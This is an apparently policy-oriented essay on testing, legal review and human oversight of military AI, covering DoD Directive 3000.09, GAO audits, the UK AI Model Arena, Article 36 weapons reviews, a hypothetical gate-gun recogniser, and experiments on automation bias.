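The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), centrally sets some triggers for reviewing and retesting autonomous weapons. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. After initial operational testing, testers must also check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, they test how it behaves in that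 state.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would probably not cover a recogniser that only marks vehicles on a guard's screen. If the army used the same model to point out targets for the gate gun, the directive would cover it as part of a weapon. But in either case, a bad update could lead a guard to shoot an innocent driver.

It can also be hard to tell when a weapon has changed enough to need a new review. A departmental working group advises on this, but only when the service that owns the weapon asks. Twenty small updates might each look trivial but together produce a weapon that nobody approved. Testers can guard against this by comparing each new version with the one officials approved as well as with the previous one.

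These rules may soon change, because the Pentagon will update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires testing of AI systems across the national security agencies. It also directs the agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should give testers notice of a new version before soldiers use it. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum doesn't name an office to ensure this or direct any money to it.

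The largest gap concerns generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The department's 2024 manual excludes it until test procedures mature, and the 2025 guidebook leaves most of it to a later edition. Kane and Chaudhry argue that "test now, deploy forever" cannot work for models that do many tasks and change constantly. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the department's 30-day target for adopting new models has become a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The department's test rules are therefore least developed for the models it aims to adopt fastest.

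### GAO's review of American test policy

The December 2025 audit dealt with weapons in general. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies:

- Testers take part early, while managers are still deciding what to buy and how. For the recogniser, they could insist on access to the contractor's data before anyone signs.
- Teams test in repeated rounds, and each round shapes the next version.
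- Testers use digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system, and digital threads, which link its data from design onwards.
- Users comment throughout, under an agreement that sets out how and when.

The department's policies included parts of these practices for software and urgent purchases. The policies largely omitted the practices for major programmes and the "middle tier" (a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding), although these two routes account for most weapons spending. A recogniser bought as software might therefore be tested better than the same model built into an armoured vehicle.

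GAO also examined eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that they had used the practices. Officials from nearly half of the programmes had not consulted testers when planning how to buy the weapon. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. Officials at the service's test centre said that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers learned of faults later than they could have.

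The Army's test command has built computer models of its vehicle ranges, so it can run far more trials than a physical range allows, including trials in weather conditions that aren't present that day. Testers with a similar model of the base gate could simulate snow in July. That should expose crude faults, but somebody would still have to check that the simulated snow resembled real snow.

GAO recommends that the defence secretary and the secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy each require testers' advice on how to buy a weapon, repeated testing with digital twins and digital threads, and agreements for continuing input from users. These three requirements, repeated for each of the four secretaries, make up 12 of GAO's 13 recommendations. In the thirteenth, GAO asks the department to put the requirement for testers' advice into its acquisition policy also.

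The department accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Army accepted all three of its recommendations. The Air Force also accepted all three of its own, but considered that existing policy already met two of them, which GAO disputed. The Navy rejected user agreements because its policy already calls for programmes to work with fleet operators when choosing test tasks and conditions. GAO replied that this is not a process for getting users' views throughout testing. For the recogniser, the Navy's approach would let guards help design the trial, while GAO's would also bring them back after each new version.

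The department also argued that its test policies have no authority over how programmes plan their purchases, so acquisition policy would have to change first. According to GAO, all 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. The department planned to revise its test policies by the end of 2026 but did not plan to finish revising its acquisition policies until January 2028. Unless it revises the relevant parts of the acquisition policies early, it will finish the test policies before making the acquisition changes that it said had to come first.

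The department had asked GAO to estimate what the changes would cost and save, but GAO did not. Although the audit gives good evidence that the policies lack these practices, it doesn't measure how many faults the practices would have caught or how much sooner they would have caught them.

### Cuts to the operational test office

While GAO was finishing that audit, the Pentagon was shrinking the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. The military services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes, judges whether the testing is adequate and reports to Congress. It also wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI.

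Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025 in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The order left the office with 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support within seven days. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. By January 2026 the number of authorised posts had risen to 45.

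The department argued that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. The office would keep its statutory work, and the department would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth made a broader argument in November 2025, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In a later speech on AI, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks.

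This argument has some merit. A weapon that is still in testing protects nobody, and a soldier with no defence against drones may sensibly prefer a poor one to none. The argument is weaker for software that people are likely to trust too much. A guard with a bad recogniser may do worse than a guard with binoculars, and the army will not know whether the software helps or harms until somebody tests it. Kane and Chaudhry add that soldiers learn to distrust and work around a model when nobody has established how it fails, so hurried testing may not even speed up real use.

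In June 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a second audit under the same title, examined the effects of the order. The staff who assess individual programmes told the auditors they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for any drone or sensor that an enemy can jam. The end of one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

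GAO reports that the office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes finishing testing, merging or being cancelled, rather than from the cuts. The load per person still seems to have grown, from about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order to about 3.8 once the office was back to 45 posts. These ratios are rough, because they count administrative posts and leave out military staff and contractors.

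Oversight is thinnest in the middle tier. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. The office's staff worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid tests that the law requires for major programmes. GAO asked Congress to consider explicitly requiring oversight of the middle tier.

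The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. These changes could slow the promised extension of the AI manual to generative models. They could also weaken retesting, because the 2023 directive makes the office's director responsible for ordering some of the tests that follow a change to an autonomous weapon.

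GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It confirmed no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts, but this is only mildly reassuring, since the staff had warned about shortfalls that nobody documents. Much of GAO's evidence came from the office's own staff, who have reason to want a larger workforce. The department had not provided figures that settled the matter either. Congress had told the office to report within 60 days of its 2026 funding law on how the changes affected testing, and by May it had not done so. Also in May, GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department had cut about 10% of its civilian employees in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects.

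### Britain's AI Model Arena

The British pilot addresses an earlier stage, when a ministry has many suppliers and knows little about whose software works. *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the UK Ministry of Defence's November 2025 announcement, describes a platform meant to assess up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. The Royal Navy had already tried testing several suppliers' models side by side. A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway, a defence trade publication, that every supplier gets the same problem and that the platform applies the same criteria automatically. Suppliers receive feedback to help them improve their models, and those that do well go on to fuller testing before deployment.

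A competition announced in September 2026 shows how this could feed into development. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invites suppliers to submit models that detect military objects from autonomous drones operating in a swarm. The first stage, planned for 16 September to 11 October, tests the models on the task instead of relying on written proposals alone. In the second, planned to run until 30 October, the remaining suppliers work with military users and increasingly representative data. A third stage is due in early 2027. The ministry also offers suppliers feedback from live exercises.

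The more models a ministry compares, the more likely it is that one will do well by luck. If 100 suppliers each entered a recogniser with a true error rate just above 1%, about five of them would make no mistakes in a 300-vehicle test and would look better than the others, even though they were not. Feedback makes this worse if suppliers can adjust their models to the same test pictures and try again. The ministry can deal with both problems by testing the winners once more on new pictures.

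The announcement also predicted that automated evaluation would ultimately give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. The ministry does not appear to have published any results from the Arena, so readers cannot check this. The most informative comparison would be between the winning models' Arena scores and their error rates in the live exercises.

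## Legal review when systems keep changing

Test results also go to the military lawyers who conduct legal reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty starts with study and development, lawyers should see a design while engineers can still change it.

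The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews anyway. Each state chooses its own review procedure and need not publish its findings.

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. They also check whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. Lawyers can answer that last question for a rifle mostly from its design, but for a gun that relies on AI, the answer depends on how often the software mistakes civilians for attackers and what happens when it does.

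### What reviewers need and what they can return

Suppose the army connects the vehicle recogniser to the gun at the base gate. The software marks a vehicle as hostile, and the gun fires only if the guard orders it to. The lawyers need the designers to describe the intended targets and surroundings, the guard's tasks, and what the gun does if the camera fails. They need the testers to provide error rates for the exact version the army will use, broken down by vehicle type, and the results of trials with ordinary guards.

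| Reviewers' answer | Example | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The army may use version 2 as described | The commander, who must keep to the description |
| Conditions | The guard must check each mark through binoculars | Trainers and interface designers |
| Limits on use | No use in snow or against people on foot | Whoever configures the gun |
| Refusal | The gun may not fire on the software's mark alone | Designers, or the officials who can cancel the project |

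If a legal memorandum rules out using the gun in snow, somebody has to turn that limit into a software requirement, a training exercise or a standing order, because the memorandum alone will not stop a guard from firing it. The lawyers should check that this has happened before the gun enters service.

### When a changed system counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define the word. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review as new. A modification can therefore require another review, but this does not establish which modifications do.

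Lawyers may not hear about it when a military adds or changes AI in its systems. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a military may acquire AI as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software shared by several systems. A new gun obviously calls for a weapons review, but officials who order an upgrade to a camera that already sends data to a gun may think of it as maintenance.

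The first approval can make later decisions easier if it is specific. For example, the lawyers could approve a named version of the gate gun for marking vehicles on a paved road in daylight, with a guard checking every mark. Most later changes would then be clearly inside or outside the approval. If they simply approved "the gate gun", nobody could say whether a retrained model was covered. But a very narrow approval would send the army back to its lawyers for every repair.

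### Directive 3000.09

The United States has a written test for re-approving autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

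At the first approval, the officials check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they check for a completed legal review and results from realistic tests. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

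A modified weapon goes back to the senior officials only if it differs "substantially" from the one they approved. But the armed services must ensure that lawyers review any intended "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so lawyers may have to examine changes that never reach the senior officials.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior approval. One is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Another is a weapon that defends an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises it and it selects only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The gate gun would fall under the first exemption if the guard selected each vehicle. If the gun chose its own targets while the guard supervised, the army might claim the second exemption, although a car approaching the gate usually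 has a driver, and the exemption doesn't cover selecting people as targets. The department's acquisition rules are supposed to require officials to document why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

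Outsiders cannot tell how well the threshold for re-approval works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process. The public does not know whether any modified weapon has had to get a second approval.

The January 2023 text of the directive is probably still in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version in March. On 5 June the White House ordered the department to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. In early December there was still no public sign of a new version.

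Yearly review would suit rules about fast-changing software, but US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned in a June letter whether the first deadline of 90 days left time to analyse the risks to American troops. Gallego also warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Senators Coons and Reed (2026) proposed writing requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The department can rewrite its own directive but would need Congress to repeal a statute. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

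### Four changes to the gate gun

In this example, the lawyers have approved version 2 of the recogniser for use with the gun, to mark vehicles in daylight when there is no snow. The guard still gives every order to fire.

The contractor discovers that an intruder could break into the recogniser's computer and sends a security patch. The targets, the model and the guard's tasks stay the same, and delaying the patch for legal review would leave the computer open to attack. But the patch could have side effects. It might slow the computer so that a mark appears after the vehicle has passed, and the guard might then fire at the next vehicle. Engineers can check for this by running stored video through the old and new software and comparing the marks and their timing. If both match, a fresh legal review would add nothing, but if either differs, the patch has changed how the recogniser behaves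 and the lawyers should hear about it.

Version 3 of the gun's model, retrained for the same task, catches pick-up trucks that version 2 missed. The lawyers approved version 2 partly because of its error rates, and those figures don't describe version 3, which might mistake more ambulances for attackers. But the gun's purpose, targets and surroundings have not changed, so if version 3 meets every limit in the original approval on vehicles it has never seen, the legal question and its answer stay the same. Directive 3000.09 lists changed algorithms among the possible grounds for re-approval, but that doesn't settle whether version 3 needs it, because retraining changes the values inside a model and often leaves the algorithm that produced them unchanged. A short legal check of the new test results seems enough, unless the errors have shifted towards a group that the lawyers had reason to worry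 about.

**The same model is used on a new class of target.** The recogniser can also detect people, and after an attack on foot, the commander wants it to mark people as targets for the gun. This may take one change in a settings menu and no new code. But the law protects people in ways that don't apply to vehicles. A person may be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and carrying a rifle to protect a flock does not make a civilian a lawful target. Nobody tested whether the software or the guard can recognise these situations on a screen. An officer in a hurry could still argue that the lawyers have already approved both the gun and the model, and that a guard will judge each case.

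The case for a full review is therefore much stronger for this change than for the patch, even though the patch alters more code. Yet Directive 3000.09 might not require senior approval for this change. As long as the guard selects each person, the gun remains semi-autonomous and exempt, so the legal review would be the main safeguard. If the gun selected people itself, it would lose the exemption for defences against materiel and would need senior approval.

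Suppose the recogniser keeps learning in the field, adjusting itself each night to the marks that guards accepted or rejected during the day. By the end of the first week, the army is using a model that no lawyer or tester has seen. The enemy could also train it, for example by sending the same harmless van through every morning until the software learns to ignore it. Supporters could reply that the lawyers approved the system knowing it would learn, and that a frozen model would soon fall behind an enemy who changes disguises every few weeks.

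That reply works only if the approval sets limits that somebody can check. The base has enough traffic to check the 1% limit on false marks every night, if someone records what each vehicle was. But it would also have to stage a new set of attacks every day to check how many attackers the software misses. A safer design would let a copy of the model learn while the approved version runs the gate. Every month or so, the army could test the copy and put it into service, and the lawyers could treat it like any other retrained model.

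### Software that advises but does not fire

Before the army connected it to the gun, the recogniser only put marks on a screen. States and scholars disagree about whether such decision-support systems need a weapons review. Article 36 covers "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons, but the treaty defines neither term.

One argument for reviewing software that advises commanders is that its advice can largely determine an attack. Regan, writing for the Lieber Institute, lists technical choices that affect whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, including the confidence level at which software classes a person as a militant and the data from which it estimates how many people are inside a building. If that estimate is too low, a commander may approve an unlawfully disproportionate strike while believing that the decision was careful. Regan also reports the criticism that Israeli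 orders to strike as many targets in Gaza as quickly as possible left people less able to weigh other information. He cites the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who call the lack of rules for such software "unregulation".

The opposing argument is that commanders must already check the lawfulness of every attack, whatever advice they receive. Maps, translations and intelligence reports have always shaped attacks, and few people would call a map a weapon. Reviewing everything that influences a strike would leave lawyers too little time to review weapons. Directive 3000.09 partly reflects this view. It classifies a weapon that points out possible targets to its operator as semi-autonomous, but it doesn't cover software that is not part of a weapon.

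Some American analysts want the coming update to move this boundary. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the decision to kill is shifting from the drone to the software that commands it, and that such software should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Its proposed definition still requires the software to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would not cover a program that lists targets for an officer to approve. But the paper also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include that program. Lawyers would have very different workloads under the two versions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for a more modest tightening of terms, because people routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous"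 interchangeably.

It might be practical to limit legal review to software that singles out particular people or objects for attack. That would include the recogniser and Israel's target lists, but not maps. Chatbots would still be hard to classify, since an officer can ask one to translate a report and then to rank the buildings mentioned in it. Lawyers would have to approve the chatbot for particular tasks, and somebody would have to notice when officers started using it for others.

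The comparison with maps is also weaker for software that works faster than its users can check its output. An officer with an hour and several sources can correct a bad recommendation, but a guard with four seconds probably can't. A reviewer should therefore ask how much time and independent evidence the human will have, and make that time and evidence a condition of approval.

### Scaling the review to the change

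Reviews take up lawyers' time and can discourage people from building a system at all. An article in Lawfare says that some leaders in the US defence department saw the extra review under the earlier version of Directive 3000.09 as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. The article attributes this to the review's unclear scope and purpose, so clearer rules might reduce the burden without removing the review.

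Frequent updates quickly add to the work of legal review. If a contractor updates the recogniser every two weeks and a full review takes a lawyer ten working days, the year's 26 reviews take 260 days, more than one lawyer's working year for a single product. If only two of the updates need a full review and the other 24 need half a day each, the total falls to 32 days. These durations are invented, but the time saved would be large under most plausible figures.

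The Department of Defense already scales its tests this way. It runs "tailored" tests for a new operating state and may retest the whole system when the weapon moves between states differently. Legal review could follow the same pattern, though the four cases suggest that lawyers should check how the weapon's use and errors have changed before they consider how much of the code is new.

Goussac and Boulanin argue that buying in repeated rounds can make responsibility clearer if a military builds accountability into each decision point. For legal review, that could mean attaching a one-page note to every update, in which a named engineer states what changed and a named lawyer decides how much review it needs. Goussac and Boulanin also conclude from states' legal obligations that buyers need to be able to test suppliers' claims themselves. This matters more for a half-day review than for a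 full one, because a lawyer with half a day has no time to question the suppliers' figures.

When the depth of legal review depends on the size of an update, the weak point is deciding which updates are minor. Contractors facing a deadline and busy lawyers both have a reason to call a retrained model a minor fix. An army could discourage this by picking a few "minor" updates at random each year and giving them a full review. If those reviews kept finding serious problems, the army would know its threshold for full review was too high.

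## Configuration, operators and commanders

Lawyers may have approved the vehicle recogniser for use in daylight without snow, but a commander still has many decisions to make before guards rely on it. Suppose the army sends it to a second base, at the edge of a market town. The model is the same one that passed its tests, but the road, the traffic and the guards are new. The operation loop, the fastest of the four in the SOTEF model, begins at this point.

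### Setting up the recogniser

The commander first decides whether to use the recogniser at all. Heijnen and colleagues suggest that an AI system could help by explaining the risks of using it. For the recogniser, the explanation could be a plain list of conditions in which it has failed, as long as somebody keeps the list up to date.

The commander also limits use of the software to the paved approach road, between an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset. It stays off on market days, when livestock trailers and crowded minibuses fill the road.

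Staff also confirm that they have installed the version the testers passed, and that pictures from the new camera resemble the ones used in the tests. For the first week, they hide the software's marks from the guards and compare them with what the guards find unaided. This shows how well the software performs on local traffic before anyone depends on it.

The commander also sets limits on what the software may do and what a guard may do in response to a mark. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, list several kinds of limit in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, including bounds on time, place and behaviour, preset responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting. If the camera freezes, for instance, the screen should go blank instead of showing the last mark.

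Commanders have to decide how long one operator can watch a screen. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which people looked for undersea threats with the help of automatic cues. The cues did not improve detection even when participants were alert, and fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms. Tired operators should therefore check a target again even when they feel sure about it.

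The last setting is when to switch the software off. If it makes four false marks on an average day and the rule is to stop at ten in a day, chance alone would trigger a stop about three times a year. That seems acceptable in exchange for catching a real fault on the day it appears. Any guard should be able to switch the software off, but only an officer who has investigated the cause should restart it.

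Heijnen and colleagues call the configuration stage neglected because people discuss how to design a system responsibly or how to operate it, but not the time in between. An autonomous drone is clearly configured just before its mission. The timing is much less clear for software that classifies pictures from a sensor that runs continuously, so they want designers to define in advance what counts as configuration. For the recogniser, that could be any change of camera, model version, threshold or commander. Without such a rule, a new commander may inherit settings chosen for last year's traffic without knowing they exist.

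### Control before, during and after

People who set limits in advance have time to think and can consult lawyers and engineers, but they can plan only for situations they foresee. A guard who intervenes in real time can respond to situations nobody foresaw. People who review events afterwards have the most complete evidence but can do the least about what has already happened.

Live control also demands a lot of the person exercising it. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose, the means to change what the system does, time to act, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. A car at 72 km/h covers the last 100 metres to the gate in five seconds. The guard is free to choose and has a switch, but has hardly any time to work out why the software marked the car.

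Boardman and McNeish call human control "nominal" when a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. That person may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a machine they could barely influence. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" encourages this because it sets no minimum quality for the human's part and draws attention away from people's earlier choices. Its meaning also depends on what the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the loop includes steering, but only "on the loop" if it covers just speed and distance.

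Sometimes live intervention is impossible. Boardman and McNeish give four reasons, listed here with examples of what a commander would have to settle beforehand:

| Obstacle | Example | To settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No communications | Jamming cuts the link to a drone | Whether it returns, lands or continues, and for how long |
| Too little time | A rocket will land in ten seconds | What the defence may fire at, and in which part of the sky |
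| Too many machines | One operator has forty drones | How many may attack at once, and what makes them stop |
| Too much complexity | Software combines a hundred sources | Which evidence a person must see, and what happens if it is missing |

These decisions go out of date as the surroundings change. Boardman and McNeish expect that reassessing human control quickly during an operation will be difficult but necessary. A commander can make it easier by giving the settings an expiry date, so that the drones stay on the ground unless somebody has renewed the settings.

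### Why an approval step can fail

AI software can produce more recommendations than a careful reviewer has time to check. In a US Air Force trial described in Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, two vendors' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one vendor's output. In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. A single change to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90%.

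Even if every approval were flawless, some worries about volume would remain. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines human analysts finding 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finding 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not strike everything. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, but it suggests that the number of targets requested from the software is another setting commanders should choose deliberately.

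Displays can also mislead. If the recogniser's screen shows only a red box with the word "hostile", the guard has nothing to check the label against. Language models present wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones, as Küsters and Conradie point out in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (2026). They argue that reviewers in the United States and Israel can formally veto AI-generated targets, but that speed, volume and institutional incentives make real control improbable. Much of their evidence comes from investigative journalism, since neither military publishes its approval records.

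Guards at the gate also have a career incentive to agree with a "hostile" mark, whatever they believe. A guard who overrules the mark may let in a bomb against the computer's advice, but one who accepts a wrong mark can say that anyone would have done the same.

A second guard may help less than hoped. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* recounts a study of flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They followed the wrong cues more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and they talked to each other less before deciding. It may be better for the second guard to judge the vehicle without seeing the mark.

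### What experiments show about automation bias

The best-known large experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times without time pressure and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

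Participants then completed ten test rounds, with ten or seven seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed team member and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants in the control condition received no advice and could not change their answers.

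Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the task was harder, when the adviser was described as well tested, and when they had done badly during practice. The estimated chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine.

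Switching is not always a mistake, so that conclusion needs some care. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment gives good evidence of who follows a machine's advice, but its main measure does not separate sensible reliance from automation bias.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier public sample and looked separately at right and wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the estimated chance of following an algorithm's wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to testing,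 switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

Cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public, but the gap remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain it, though they cannot prove that. The public data also date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

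The paper also reports a result that looks more worrying: cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as the public. This figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with an algorithm's advice, so there were about 520 easier rounds with such advice. The analysis includes 516. Although the paper describes selecting only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, the count therefore seems to include rounds in which they agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

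Experiments also suggest that serving military personnel do not trust AI blindly. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information.

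This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines, but it does not show that they catch a machine's mistakes. Someone can trust a human officer more than an algorithm and still approve bad targets from both. More detail could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a civilian study, cites earlier research in which explanations led teams to defer blindly.

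The study's participants also knew that nobody would die. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) contrasts the findings with reports, which the study mentions, that Israeli operators approved some of the Lavender system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reporting on those rapid approvals was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important decision was which confidence levels to accept, and a study of operators' approvals would miss it.

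In 2024, the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested something closer to the recogniser. Their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had participants in simulated battles decide whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In simple situations, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. That is reassuring about bias, but it weakens the case for buying the software, since an army gains nothing from labels that people ignore.

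Together, these studies suggest that bias depends on the task, the display and the person's skill. An army will therefore have to measure bias in its own guards, because it cannot rely on a published figure.

### Reading overrides, hesitations and refusals

Most armies could start with the records their systems already keep. When a person overrides the software by rejecting its recommendation, designers know that either the software or the person was wrong, but they can learn little from the override rate alone.

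Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations in a month and rightly reject 20, an override rate of 2%. The rate would be the same whether the software made 20 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, or made 200 and the reviewers approved the other 180.

Seeded errors can tell the two apart. Trainers slip recommendations that they know to be wrong into an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the seeded errors, and rightly reject *R* recommendations in real use, the software's true number of errors is roughly

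W ≈ R / c

If reviewers catch 20 real errors (R = 20), the estimated total is about 20 if they also caught every seeded error, and about 200 if they caught only one in ten. This estimate assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It also assumes that people are as alert at work as in training, which is unlikely, so the true number of errors is probably higher. Trainers should seed errors only in a simulator, because a false "hostile" mark at a real gate could get a driver shot.

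Whether an override rate is low also depends on the job. Almost all of the recogniser's marks at the base are false alarms, so good guards will overrule nearly every one. If the guards at the gate overruled only 60%, they would be treating dozens of innocent drivers a month as attackers, though the same rate would sound healthy in an office that reviews target lists.

Other behaviour gives designers clues that a count of overrides misses:

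| In the records | Possible explanations | A way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Guards reject most marks on farm lorries | The model handles lorries badly, or guards wave through drivers they know | Check what the lorries really were |
| Guards take nine seconds in rain instead of three | The picture is unclear, or guards are busy with something else | Show the same pictures to rested guards |
| Guards accept marks within a second | The cases are easy, or nobody is looking | Use seeded errors |
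| A commander leaves the software off | It does not suit the base, or nobody trained the staff | Ask the commander |

As in the aircraft experiments, it helps to record the guard's own judgement before showing the software's mark, at least for a random sample of vehicles. Designers can then see whether the software changed the guard's mind and whether the change was for the better. The guard also needs a quick way to give a reason, such as a "bad picture" button. If officers use the same records to punish slow guards, the guards will learn to click faster and the records will become much less useful.

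Boardman and McNeish want armies to provide training environments in which staff learn a system's limitations in the conditions they will face. For the guards, this training should include days when the software fails without warning and days without it, so that they keep the skill they need to disagree with it. A short lecture on AI may not be enough, and could even backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right about people who know only a little about AI. Commanders need the exercises too, because they choose the threshold and the hours of use.

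### When less intervention may protect people better

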